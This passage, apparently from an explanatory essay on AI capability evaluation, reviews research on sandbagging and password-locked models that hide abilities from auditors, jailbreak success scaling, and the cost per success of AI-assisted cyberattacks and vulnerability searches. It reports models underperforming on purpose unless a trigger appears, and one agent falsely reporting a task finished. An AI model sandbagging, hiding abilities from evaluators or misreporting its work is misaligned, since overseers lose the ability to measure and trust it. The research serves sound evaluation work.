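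The irrelevant text is needed as a control because it can raise scores by itself. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that apparently random, unrelated prompts raised the scores of ordinary models as much as those of a model with a hidden ability. More information can also make a model perform worse. When the security researcher Sean Heelan gave a model more code, it found a flaw in 1 of 100 attempts, down from 8. A drop after adding information therefore doesn't show that the information would be useless to a model that could handle it.

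Taylor and colleagues also encountered a clear case in which training supplied the answer. They briefly trained models on one example of a won game of tic-tac-toe, after which most of the models won or drew nearly every game. But the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. An opponent that varied its play would have shown whether the models had become better at tic-tac-toe.

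### Models that need a password

Abilities that depend on a rare wording are hard to study because researchers know of only a few natural cases. Greenblatt and colleagues created such cases deliberately. They trained language models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The resulting "password-locked" models perform well only with the password, even though it contains no information about the task.

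Anyone who tests such a model without the password will measure the weaker model's performance, no matter how often they repeat the test. On the existential view, the tested model still has the stronger ability.

The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password by fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further on new examples. The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. For tasks that require long answers, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. One example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have been there already. Even when each subject had its own password, training on one subject usually unlocked the others.

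The method depends on good examples. When the examples came from a weak model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often well short of its own performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without showing any examples. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, but did poorly in mathematics when the locked model had learned to imitate a very weak one, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

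The researchers list several reasons why natural cases might be harder. The password acts as a simple switch, while real failures may depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained the strong behaviour into the model recently, which may make it unusually easy to bring back. In a small experiment with models that had the lock from the beginning of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples.

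Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, used triggers that were harder to find. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a trigger was present, and another team had to identify the two. The trigger for one, called Cedar, was a meaningless string at the very start of the input. The other, called Oak, did better at hacking exercises when the description of its tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

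The second team spent 160 person-hours on the first phase. They relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts, including worked examples, Bible verses and instructions to do badly. They classified one of five models correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy.

Fine-tuning worked much better. Training on a single correct example from the same task fully recovered the performance of both locked models, although the team didn't have time to try it on Oak until after the game. On the hacking exercises, this raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, whereas the trigger raised it by only 13. Either the known trigger didn't bring out all of Oak's ability, or the example taught it something. Ordinary models that had never been locked also gained about 10 points on some tests after training on one example, so an improvement doesn't prove that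 an ability was hidden.

A later method changes the model's internal signals without retraining it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared the signals inside a locked model when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, then set a few of them to the values they had during honest answers. Across eleven password-locked models, this closed 94% to 101% of the gap in accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, about as much as fine-tuning did.

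The adjustment is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers. The researchers also found it using school science questions, then used it to unlock answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. In one model, they moved the signal gradually from its locked value to its honest value. Accuracy stayed low until the signal was about 60% of the way there, then rose sharply. At least in that model, the ability behaved as if it were blocked until the signal passed a threshold.

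For these eleven models, however, Le and colleagues took the honest values from runs that used the password, which an evaluator looking for an unknown wording wouldn't have. The method recovered less on some other models, and it failed on models with a different kind of safeguard that redirects internal signals each time the model runs. Fine-tuning on a few correct examples is still the most widely used approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

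### How far scores move

Password-locked models show how much wording could matter in principle, but the effects measured in ordinary models are smaller. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a language model rephrase about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six public tests five times each, producing 264,761 new versions. They gave these to 34 models and recorded the option each model rated most probable. Because they did no sampling, differences in a model's answers across versions reflect the wording of the question.

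Scores fell significantly on the rephrased questions, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. One possible reason for the decline is that the models saw the original wordings in training, since the tests date from 2017 to 2020. The stable ranking is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because six of the 34 models averaged about 24%, roughly what guessing would give, and had little room to fall.

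Model rankings aren't always this stable across wordings. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how novel the structure of a model's output is. It compares a baseline prompt with five rewordings, using ten responses per model for each wording. The rank correlation of the models' scores between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. But one rewording drops the instruction to imagine something, so it isn't quite the same request, and novelty is more a matter of style than of success at a task.

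Sometimes rewording makes almost no difference on average. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compared prompts written for particular professions with a baseline on 280 difficult science questions and ran the comparison three times. The profession prompts were ahead by 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 percentage points. A single run could have shown a small benefit or none.

Wording can also change how consistent a model is without changing its usual answer. When Meincke and colleagues removed the instruction about how to format the answer, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on all 100 attempts fell by about 9 percentage points, and the smaller GPT-4o mini's fell by about 12. The share that each model answered correctly on a majority of attempts changed by less than 2 points, so removing the instruction would have made little difference to someone who needed only one good answer.

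Averages hide larger effects on single questions, such as the swings of about 60 points between "Please" and "I order you". Meincke and colleagues list 20 questions on which the two wordings differed by at least 22 points, ten in each direction. They did not correct for comparing 198 questions, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but not the largest.

Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions, where a model gets some answers right by guessing and can't fail halfway through a long task, so inferring from them that wording matters little for break-ins would be risky.

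### Who can find the wording

Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a person or organisation if some prompt brings it out but the person or organisation doesn't know which one. So the same capability can be hidden from a developer but available to a criminal. The risk of misuse depends on who can find the wording and how hard it is for them to find.

A novice may be able to find a wording that works just by rephrasing the request, without any expertise. With model B, a novice who makes the same request 30 times has a 5% chance of success, compared with 60% for one who rewords it at random each time. A novice could also use an effective wording by accident. For example, one whose software happened to indent tool descriptions by two spaces would have had the stronger version of Oak without knowing it.

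Experts can search more cleverly, but Cedar shows that 160 person-hours of work, only part of it spent on prompts, may find nothing. That was close to a worst case, since the other team designed the lock to resist them and it looked nothing like anything a person would naturally type. Le and colleagues cite work that found earlier password locks resisted prompting only weakly.

A program can try far more wordings than a person can. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 gives model B's 60% success rate and the rest never work. A program that tries wordings at random will need about 16,700 attempts on average for its first success. The thief with 500 dollars couldn't afford this at a dollar an attempt, but at a cent an attempt it would cost him about 167 dollars. The search is slow because failed attempts don't help the program choose the next wording. If some wordings got the model halfway into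 the server, the program could start from those.

The argument that a shared prompt removes the barrier rests on how easy a wording is to copy once somebody has found it. If the finder publishes it, a novice can paste it in and get the same 60% success rate as the expert who found it, at about $1.67 per success. On this argument, evaluators should judge a model by its best wording, even if ordinary users would almost never come across it, because one discovery changes what everyone can do.

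The developer can also read a published prompt. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can block that wording or retrain the model, which may restore the barrier within days. Other wordings may still work, though, and thieves may have got in before the fix. If the model's weights are public, the developer cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

Another objection is that prompts often don't transfer. The phrase that helped GPT-4o most on one science question was no help on average, and in the auditing game different ordinary models responded to different prompts. A wording published for one server may fail on another server or a later model. This objection is stronger for wordings that happen to suit one task than for those that end a refusal, since a refusal often blocks many tasks at once.

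Copying a prompt also doesn't give a novice everything its author had. The author may have used better tools or known how to recognise a successful attack among the failures, and a novice may get stuck at the first unexpected error. These gaps matter much more for some tasks than others. In the break-in, the novice can see whether the customer records have arrived, but someone following a laboratory protocol may not know for weeks whether it worked.

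Finally, the prompt may supply the knowledge needed for the attack. If a published prompt succeeds because it names the flaw and gives the command, its author has published an attack, and much of the uplift comes from the author's knowledge. A better model might add little uplift. But a novice can still use the prompt to break in, so the firm has as much reason to worry as before, and the remedy is to fix the flaw.

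## What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

Someone with a wording that works one time in a hundred can run it repeatedly. How much this helps him depends on the success rate, the price of an attempt and whether the attempts tend to fail together. Assume for now that he can see immediately, and for free, whether an attempt worked. This is nearly true for the thief, but on other tasks checking can cost more than the attempts.

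### The arithmetic

Let p be the success rate on one task under fixed conditions, and suppose that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The thief gets in unless every attempt fails, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

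For the invented model, p is 1%, so the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one break-in is therefore about 63%.

The thief needs N attempts on average to get a success. He always makes a first attempt, and if it fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, he still needs N more on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. If each attempt costs c dollars, the expected cost per success is c/p.

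| Success rate p | Average attempts per success (also the cost in dollars, at a dollar each) | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 100 | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 10% | 10 | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |

A thief who can pay for exactly the average number of attempts needed for one success still fails more than a third of the time when the success rate is low. To be 95% sure of succeeding, he needs about three times that many. When the success rate p is small, the chance of at least one success in k attempts depends almost entirely on the product of p and k, so ten times as many attempts make up for a success rate ten times lower. A model that succeeds a tenth as often, at a tenth of the price per attempt, is just as useful to someone who can retry freely.

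### What a success costs

*When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, proposes that evaluators report the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded, which estimates c/p. On one of Irregular's challenges, which involved badly used cryptography, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run, or about $224 per success. On a harder challenge, which involved moving between machines on a network, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. The challenge with the higher success rate was more than four times as expensive to solve.

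Irregular's main reason is that many criminals can attack a large number of systems, try each one several times and suffer little when they fail, while defenders struggle to tell real threats from noise. If the cost of trying again is the only thing stopping such an attacker, the evaluator should measure that cost. Irregular also thinks that success rates invite a false comparison with exams. Repeated failure in an exam suggests a lack of skill, but a model may have a skill and show it inconsistently. A lower price can also matter when ability hasn't changed. A new model might make a $100,000 attack possible for $1,000 with the same success rate as the old model.

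Cheap models can also beat better ones on this measure. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) compared models of that year on software repairs. Five attempts per task with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of the tasks for $10.80 in total. One attempt per task with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

Irregular admits several limits. Prices fall, so a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Evaluators should therefore repeat their tests or report token counts as well as dollars. Costs also differ between actors: a criminal who has invested in good tools may pay less than the evaluator did, and one who can't reproduce the evaluator's set-up will pay more. Live systems have defences that test systems often lack, which can make a success more expensive. Some targets also allow few tries, because a failed attempt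 alerts the defenders or removes the means of access, and Irregular accepts that for those targets the success rate matters more than the price.

The figure is also an average, so it is more useful to a criminal with many targets than to one who needs a particular break-in. To be 95% sure of solving the cryptography challenge at least once, someone would have to budget for 175 runs, or about $667. The network challenge would take 71 runs, or about $2,850.

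A cost estimate from a small sample is much less certain than a single dollar figure makes it look. Based on one success in 100 attempts, the true cost of the invented break-in might be $18 or $4,000. Irregular's 4.16% success rate matches one success in 24 runs. If the sample was that small, the true cost could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

The price of a success also depends on when the evaluator gives up on an attempt. Irregular's successful runs on the network challenge cost $7.15 on average, because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs could continue to the limit of 1,000 steps. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AISI and Irregular describe how the price changes as the limit rises. A success is expensive at a very low limit because hardly any attempts succeed. The price falls as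 more attempts succeed, then rises again when the extra money mostly goes on attempts that have already gone irrecoverably wrong. Both organisations found this dip on subsets of their hard challenges.

AISI's results allow a rough estimate of the token budget that gives the lowest cost per success. Its success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so they grew with the logarithm of the budget. Let B be the budget per attempt and B₀ the smallest budget at which the model ever succeeds. If every attempt spends its whole budget, the cost per success is proportional to B / ln(B/B₀), which is lowest when B is about 2.7 times B₀. The best budget is somewhat higher in practice, because successful attempts stop early. Someone who wants the most successes for their money would therefore use much shorter attempts than an evaluator looking for the hardest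 task a model can do.

### Why extra attempts often add less

The formula for pass@k needs the success rate on each task, but people often have only an average over many tasks. Brown and colleagues measured pass@k directly, with up to 10,000 attempts on each task. The table compares their results with what the formula gives if every task has the average success rate.

| Model and tasks | Solved on one attempt | Attempts per task | Formula, using the average | Measured |
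|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 10,000 | about 86% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software repair | 15.9% | 250 | over 99.9% | 56% |

Gemma-2B, a small model, still solved more than 300 times as many programming problems with 10,000 attempts as with one. But the formula overestimates the gain from retrying because tasks vary in difficulty. The model needs only a few attempts to solve some of them, while others are nearly or completely beyond it.

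Suppose the invented model's 1% success rate is an average over many servers. On one server in ten it succeeds 10% of the time, and on the other nine it never succeeds, because it doesn't recognise their weakness. A thief who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen server has only about a 10% chance of getting in, whereas the formula with p = 1% gives 63%. After 20 failures on the same server, there is a 98.7% chance that it is one where the model never succeeds, and the chance that the next attempt will work has fallen from 1% to 0.13%. To someone who knows only the average, the attempts seem to fail for a shared reason.

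If the thief doesn't mind which server he gets into, though, he can try each one once, and his expected cost per success is still 100 dollars despite the blind spots. Irregular's measure fits this thief well if the evaluator's tasks resemble his targets. It can be far too low for a thief who needs one particular server, because if that server is a blind spot, he will never get in.

Brown and colleagues found that the share of solved tasks often followed a power law in the number of attempts. Once most tasks are solved, each doubling of the attempts removes roughly the same fraction of the unsolved ones. Jailbreaking researchers had found power laws too. The pattern had puzzled researchers because the formula predicts a much faster, exponential fall, in which each extra attempt removes the same fraction. Blind spots explain the difference.

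Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, re-examined attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially as attempts increased, but the average over all of them usually followed a power law. They showed that the two patterns are compatible because a small fraction of tasks have tiny success rates and keep failing long after the rest have succeeded.

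The average of many exponential curves can be a power law. For example, suppose the success rates of a set of tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average chance that k attempts at a task all fail is the integral of (1 − p)^k over p from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). After nine attempts, a tenth of the tasks are still unsolved. If every task had the average success rate of 50%, only about 0.2% would still be unsolved.

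Schaeffer and colleagues proved in general that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate after k attempts follows a power law, falling like k^(−b), exactly when the density of tasks with success rate p behaves like p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. A smaller b means that more tasks have success rates near zero and each extra attempt helps less. This also explains why jailbreaking succeeded on Llama 3 8B much faster than any power law would predict. Every harmful request worked on that model within the attempts allowed, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a similar result in a simplified model, where the hardest inputs alone set the exponent, provided that the predictor has no systematic error.

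These findings make it risky to predict the effect of 10,000 attempts from the first 100. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that some sets of tasks may not follow a power law, or may do so only after many attempts. The failure rate might drop quickly at first, as the moderately hard tasks are solved, and then slowly, so a curve fitted to the early attempts would be too optimistic. They instead estimate how success rates are spread across tasks, assuming a beta distribution, which can take many shapes, and calculate pass@k from that. They also give more of the testing budget to the hardest tasks, because a task with a 25% success rate and one with a 75% rate are both almost certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts.

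Changing the prompt, the tools or the model can remove a blind spot, as a new wording could with model B, but it doesn't always help. None of the eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested solved any programming-contest problem, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

### Failures with a common cause

The exponential curves for individual problems are weaker evidence of independence than they look. Brown and colleagues used the standard estimate of pass@k, which calculates from the total number of successes on a task how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one. This gives a nearly exponential curve whatever order the successes came in, so a long run of failures with one cause wouldn't show up in it. Separate samples from a model that only writes text should be close to independent anyway, but an attack that runs over a network for several minutes has more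 ways to go wrong.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately insecure server, with the same instructions and nearly the same software. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three of the server's services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25.

All 39 of Claude's failures occurred when Anthropic's service was overloaded and returned errors, which ended the run. With a 61% success rate, the formula gives a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 of ten failures in a row, but during an outage ten failures would be close to certain. A criminal who starts all of his attempts in the same hour may therefore do much worse than the formula predicts, while one who spreads them over a week will do about as well as predicted.

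Among the other models, the Qwen model ended 52 runs too early by reporting that it had finished, typically after breaking into one or two services, and GPT-4o-mini used up its limit of 25 steps in 23 runs. Retrying can still work, since the same model succeeded in other runs. But because each model's failures of this kind share a cause, a small change in the set-up could remove many of them at once. If the Qwen model continued each time it stopped too early, its success rate might be far above 25%.

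Erdem's server was an easy target, and his software prompted models to move on when they stalled, so the rates are weak evidence about harder break-ins. Using a wider variety of strategies also did not guarantee more success. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in 100 runs and Gemini used only 48, but Gemini succeeded much more often.

A model can also do better on later attempts if it reads its earlier failures and corrects them. Kazdan and colleagues exclude this by assuming fresh attempts with a fixed success rate. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers within a single attempt. Repeated submission improved results on all the benchmarks where they studied it. Telling models only whether an answer was right helped most on a set of expert-level questions and a set of software repairs.

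McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Separate attempts helped most on plain questions. They helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a computer it changes as it goes, probably because each new attempt has to repeat everything the last one achieved. In an extreme case, AISI tested models on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours and found that no model could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of five million tokens each would have used more tokens than one attempt of 30 million and achieved less.

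### Two searches at scale

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of searches for software flaws that Anthropic ran with its own model. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total, or less than $20 each. They found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws.

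The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The cost of a success therefore depends on which findings the searcher would have counted as one. If "several dozen" findings means about 40, each cost up to about $500 on average. Someone who wanted only the 27-year-old flaw might have had to pay for the whole search.

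These runs differ from the invented thief's attempts in two ways. Anthropic pointed each run at a different part of the code, partly so that the model wouldn't find the same flaw hundreds of times. Also, finding a flaw is easier than using it to break in. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it never turned one into a working remote attack, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did build attacks that work for someone who already has an account on the machine.

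Low success rates can also be short-lived. In an experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced only two working attacks in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. If the number of attempts was similar, the success rate rose about ninetyfold in one generation, more than most people could make up for by retrying the older model.

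In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, reported a search for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. Working entirely in simulation, they ran two models on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two contracts that it could exploit, worth $3,694 together. Running the cheaper model, GPT-5, once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 a contract.

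The search cost $1,738 for each vulnerable contract it found and brought in an average of $1,847, leaving an average profit of $109. It paid for itself even though the success rate was about 0.07%, far below what most evaluators would call a capability. But the profit was thin and depended on luck. One of the two contracts accounted for about $2,500 of the revenue, and without it the search would have lost more than $2,000. Two successes are also too few for a reliable estimate of the rate, and are consistent with a true cost per vulnerable contract anywhere from about $480 to about $14,000.

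Xiao and colleagues expect the cost to fall. Most of the money was spent on contracts where the model found nothing, and a better filter would remove some of these beforehand. They also found that the median number of tokens in a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models, which they calculate would give 3.4 times as many successes for the same money. That estimate may be too optimistic for a search like theirs, because cheaper successful runs barely reduce the total cost if the runs that find nothing stay as expensive.

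Xiao and colleagues gave each model eight tries per contract on a separate set of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. Extra tries helped newer models less than older ones, which the researchers attribute to newer models finding the best route sooner. Retrying therefore matters most for a model that is barely able to do a task.

Weaker models are becoming cheap enough to compensate for their low success rates. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *DoGNAVY-Exploit* that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, cost $4.80 a task on a hard exploitation benchmark when run with specialised software, compared with about $147 for GPT-5.6. They measure 18.94 successes per $1,000, or about $53 a success, which implies a success rate of about 9%. Yet the system solved 79 of the 225 tasks it attempted, or 35%, which would put the cost at about $14 a success. They presumably count the benchmark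 tasks it didn't attempt as failures, which nearly quadruples the cost per success.

### Attempts in a risk model

Knowing the price of a success doesn't settle how much harm to expect, because harm also depends on how many people pay it and how often. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build models of nine kinds of cyberattack from four factors:

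expected harm per year = actors × attacks per actor per year × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per successful attack.

They first estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on hacking benchmarks. The difference between the two totals is the uplift. Because the estimates are uncertain, they enter each one as a range and draw many random combinations to get a spread of possible totals.

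Retrying can enter this formula in two places, because one attack on a real target may involve many attempts by a model. Suppose that 50 thieves each attack ten servers a year, that a successful break-in does $20,000 of damage, and that the model succeeds on 1% of attempts. With one attempt per attack, the thieves break in five times a year and do $100,000 of damage. If each thief practises on a copy of the server, with up to 100 attempts per attack, the chance that an attack succeeds rises to 63%. That gives about 317 break-ins and $6.3 million of damage a year, assuming whatever works on the copy also works on the real server.

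The thieves could also skip the practice runs and use the 100 attempts on 100 times as many real servers. The chance of success per attack stays at 1%, but each thief makes 1,000 attacks a year, which gives 500 break-ins and $10 million of damage. The total is higher because a thief who practises stops at the first success and leaves the rest of his 100 attempts unused. In both cases he pays an average of $100 for each break-in. Entering both 1,000 attacks per thief and a 63% chance of success would count the same attempts twice and give $634 million of damage.

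Blind spots reduce the damage from practising much more than the damage from spreading attempts over different servers. If the model can never break into nine servers in ten, and succeeds 10% of the time on the rest, about 10% of attacks succeed after practice, causing about $1 million in damage. Spreading the attempts still causes about $10 million. An evaluator who wants to know how correlated attempts are therefore needs to ask first whether attackers care which target they hit.

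Cheaper successes may also increase the number of actors, since people who couldn't afford $1,000 for a break-in might afford $100. The number of actors and the number of attacks per actor are both hard to estimate. In a structured exercise with nine cybersecurity experts, Murray and colleagues found that estimates of uplift varied much more for quantities, such as the numbers of actors and attempts, than for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. If one expert thinks cheap retries will double the number of attacks and another thinks they will multiply it by 100, their estimates of total harm differ fiftyfold even if they agree on everything else.

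In seven of the nine models, the estimated harm was higher with the AI systems available at the time than without them. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. They publish the figures mainly so that experts can see which factor they disagree about.

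## Checking and selecting outputs

A thief who uses a model to break into a server can see at once whether the break-in worked, but other uses of a model can produce output that only looks like a success. If he asks the model for unknown flaws in the server's software, he gets many reports, some true and some false, and has to sort them himself or pay someone who can.

Suppose that an attempt costs c dollars and that a share s of attempts yields a candidate, meaning an output that claims to solve the task. Each candidate costs v dollars to check, and a share p of all attempts is correct. After N attempts he has spent N·c on attempts and N·s·v on checks, and he has N·p confirmed successes, so

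expected cost per confirmed success = (c + s·v) / p.

If checks are free, this equals the c/p for simple retrying. If checks cost far more than attempts, the cost per success depends mostly on s/p, the number of candidates he has to check for each correct one. For example, two models might each solve a task in 1% of attempts. With a model that produces nothing when it fails, he pays for one check per success, but with one that gives a confident wrong answer every time it fails, he pays for an average of 100.

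### Eight correct reports in a hundred runs

Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a 2025 experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. He had already found, by hand, a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The software could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, which can let an attacker take control. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, told it to look for this type of flaw and to report nothing rather than risk a false report, and ran the same request 100 times. The model had no tools, so it could only read the code.

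It found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66, and produced 28 false reports. These figures sum to 102 rather than 100. Heelan doesn't explain why, but a run or two may have contained more than one report. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

If each run cost 50 cents and checks were free, a confirmed success would cost 0.50/0.08, or about 6 dollars. Suppose instead that a specialist charges 100 dollars to check a report. There are 36 reports to check, so s is 36%, and a confirmed success costs (0.50 + 0.36 × 100)/0.08, or about 456 dollars, nearly all of it for checking. Halving the number of false reports would save 175 dollars per success, compared with 3 dollars from halving the price of a run.

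Heelan could sort the reports easily because he knew which flaw he was looking for. His larger run was closer to a real search. He gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering every command the file-sharing software handles, and again ran the request 100 times. Only one run found the known flaw. While reading the other outputs, he found a report of a similar flaw that he hadn't known about, and it was real.

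Heelan puts the ratio of true to false reports in that run at about 1 to 50. At the same invented prices, and with almost every run producing a report, each true report would cost about 5,000 dollars. He told a reader that a model can produce 99% nonsense without any harm if some mechanism filters it out. Whether that is right depends on the price of the filter. At 99% nonsense, the user pays for 100 checks per success, a total of one dollar if each check costs a cent and 10,000 dollars if each costs 100 dollars.

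### Checks that need no person

Newer models and automatic checks have reduced the number of false candidates and the effort needed to dismiss them. In January 2026, Heelan reported a harder test in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write exploits, programs that turn a flaw into an attack, for an unpublished flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. The models wrote more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 four. A full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost about 30 dollars.

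A program checked the exploits, so no person had to judge them. In some scenarios, the exploit had to give the attacker a command line on the machine. The program waited for a connection on the test machine, ran the exploit, and passed it a command to connect. QuickJS can't normally open connections or start other programs, so a connection showed that the exploit had worked. Heelan thinks someone can buy more successes with more tokens only if the verifier is accurate, fast and independent of people. He warns that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox. Writing an exploit for a known flaw is also a different task from finding an unknown one, so these results don't show how many false reports a newer model would produce on the Linux code.

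Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that early audits, in which GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, produced too many false positives to use at scale. In Mozilla's newer system, the model writes and runs a test case for each suspected flaw, and the system drops any it can't reproduce. Using this system with Mythos Preview, Mozilla found 271 security bugs that it fixed in a single Firefox release. It credits the improvement to both the models and the software around them, so the contribution of the checks alone is unknown.

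Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects by Mythos Preview. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had claimed. In Heelan's first run, only 22% of o3's reports were true. If each check cost $100, confirming one real flaw would cost about $450 at o3's precision and $110 at Mythos Preview's. The comparison is loose, because the models searched different code, Mythos Preview had already filtered its own findings, and Anthropic was describing its own product.

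False reports now take less effort to deal with, but the remaining work is still substantial. Anthropic describes people's capacity to sort, report and fix flaws as the new bottleneck, and says some maintainers have asked it to slow down. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, the OpenSSL project, which maintains widely used encryption software, says it received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, of which only 43 led to an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Rejecting a report takes about as much expert attention as confirming one, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to prove that nobody can exploit a suspected flaw than to show that somebody can.

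Better reports can take longer to check. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, first received reports about functions that didn't exist. The later reports are mostly accurate, but each takes hours to days to assess, and the higher-quality ones take longer. A true description of a harmless bug is harder to dismiss than a report about an invented function.

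### From a suspicion to a demonstrated attack

The cost of finding a flaw can mean quite different things. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) uses "bugonomics" to mean the economics of producing, proving and fixing security flaws, and its model prices each stage separately. A candidate is a suspected flaw, a validated finding is a confirmed flaw, and a demonstrated impact is evidence that an attacker could use the flaw under a stated threat model.

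Let G be the total spent on generating candidates, V the total spent on validating them, and I the total spent on testing their impact. If F findings turn out to be real and an attacker could exploit E of them, then

cost per validated finding = (G + V) / F,

cost per demonstrated impact = (G + V + I) / E.

The cost of a validated finding equals the cost per confirmed success above, since G is N·c, V is N·s·v and F is N·p. With the same invented prices, Heelan's first run yields candidates at about $1.39 each and validated findings at $456 each. If his eight correct reports had described eight different flaws instead of the same one, testing the impact of each flaw had cost $500, and two had proved exploitable, each demonstrated impact would have cost about $3,800. A headline could give any of these three figures as the cost of "finding a bug".

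Real campaigns show similar gaps, although nobody has published all the figures needed. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from an earlier search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, and Mozilla accepted 22, about one in five, as security vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if an expert spent half an hour to two hours on each report, at 100 to 250 dollars an hour, checking would have added between 255 and 2,545 dollars to the cost of each accepted flaw. They present this as a sensitivity check, not a measurement. They also caution that successful campaigns by wealthy organisations are overrepresented in the public record, because few people publicise a search that was overwhelmed by false positives.

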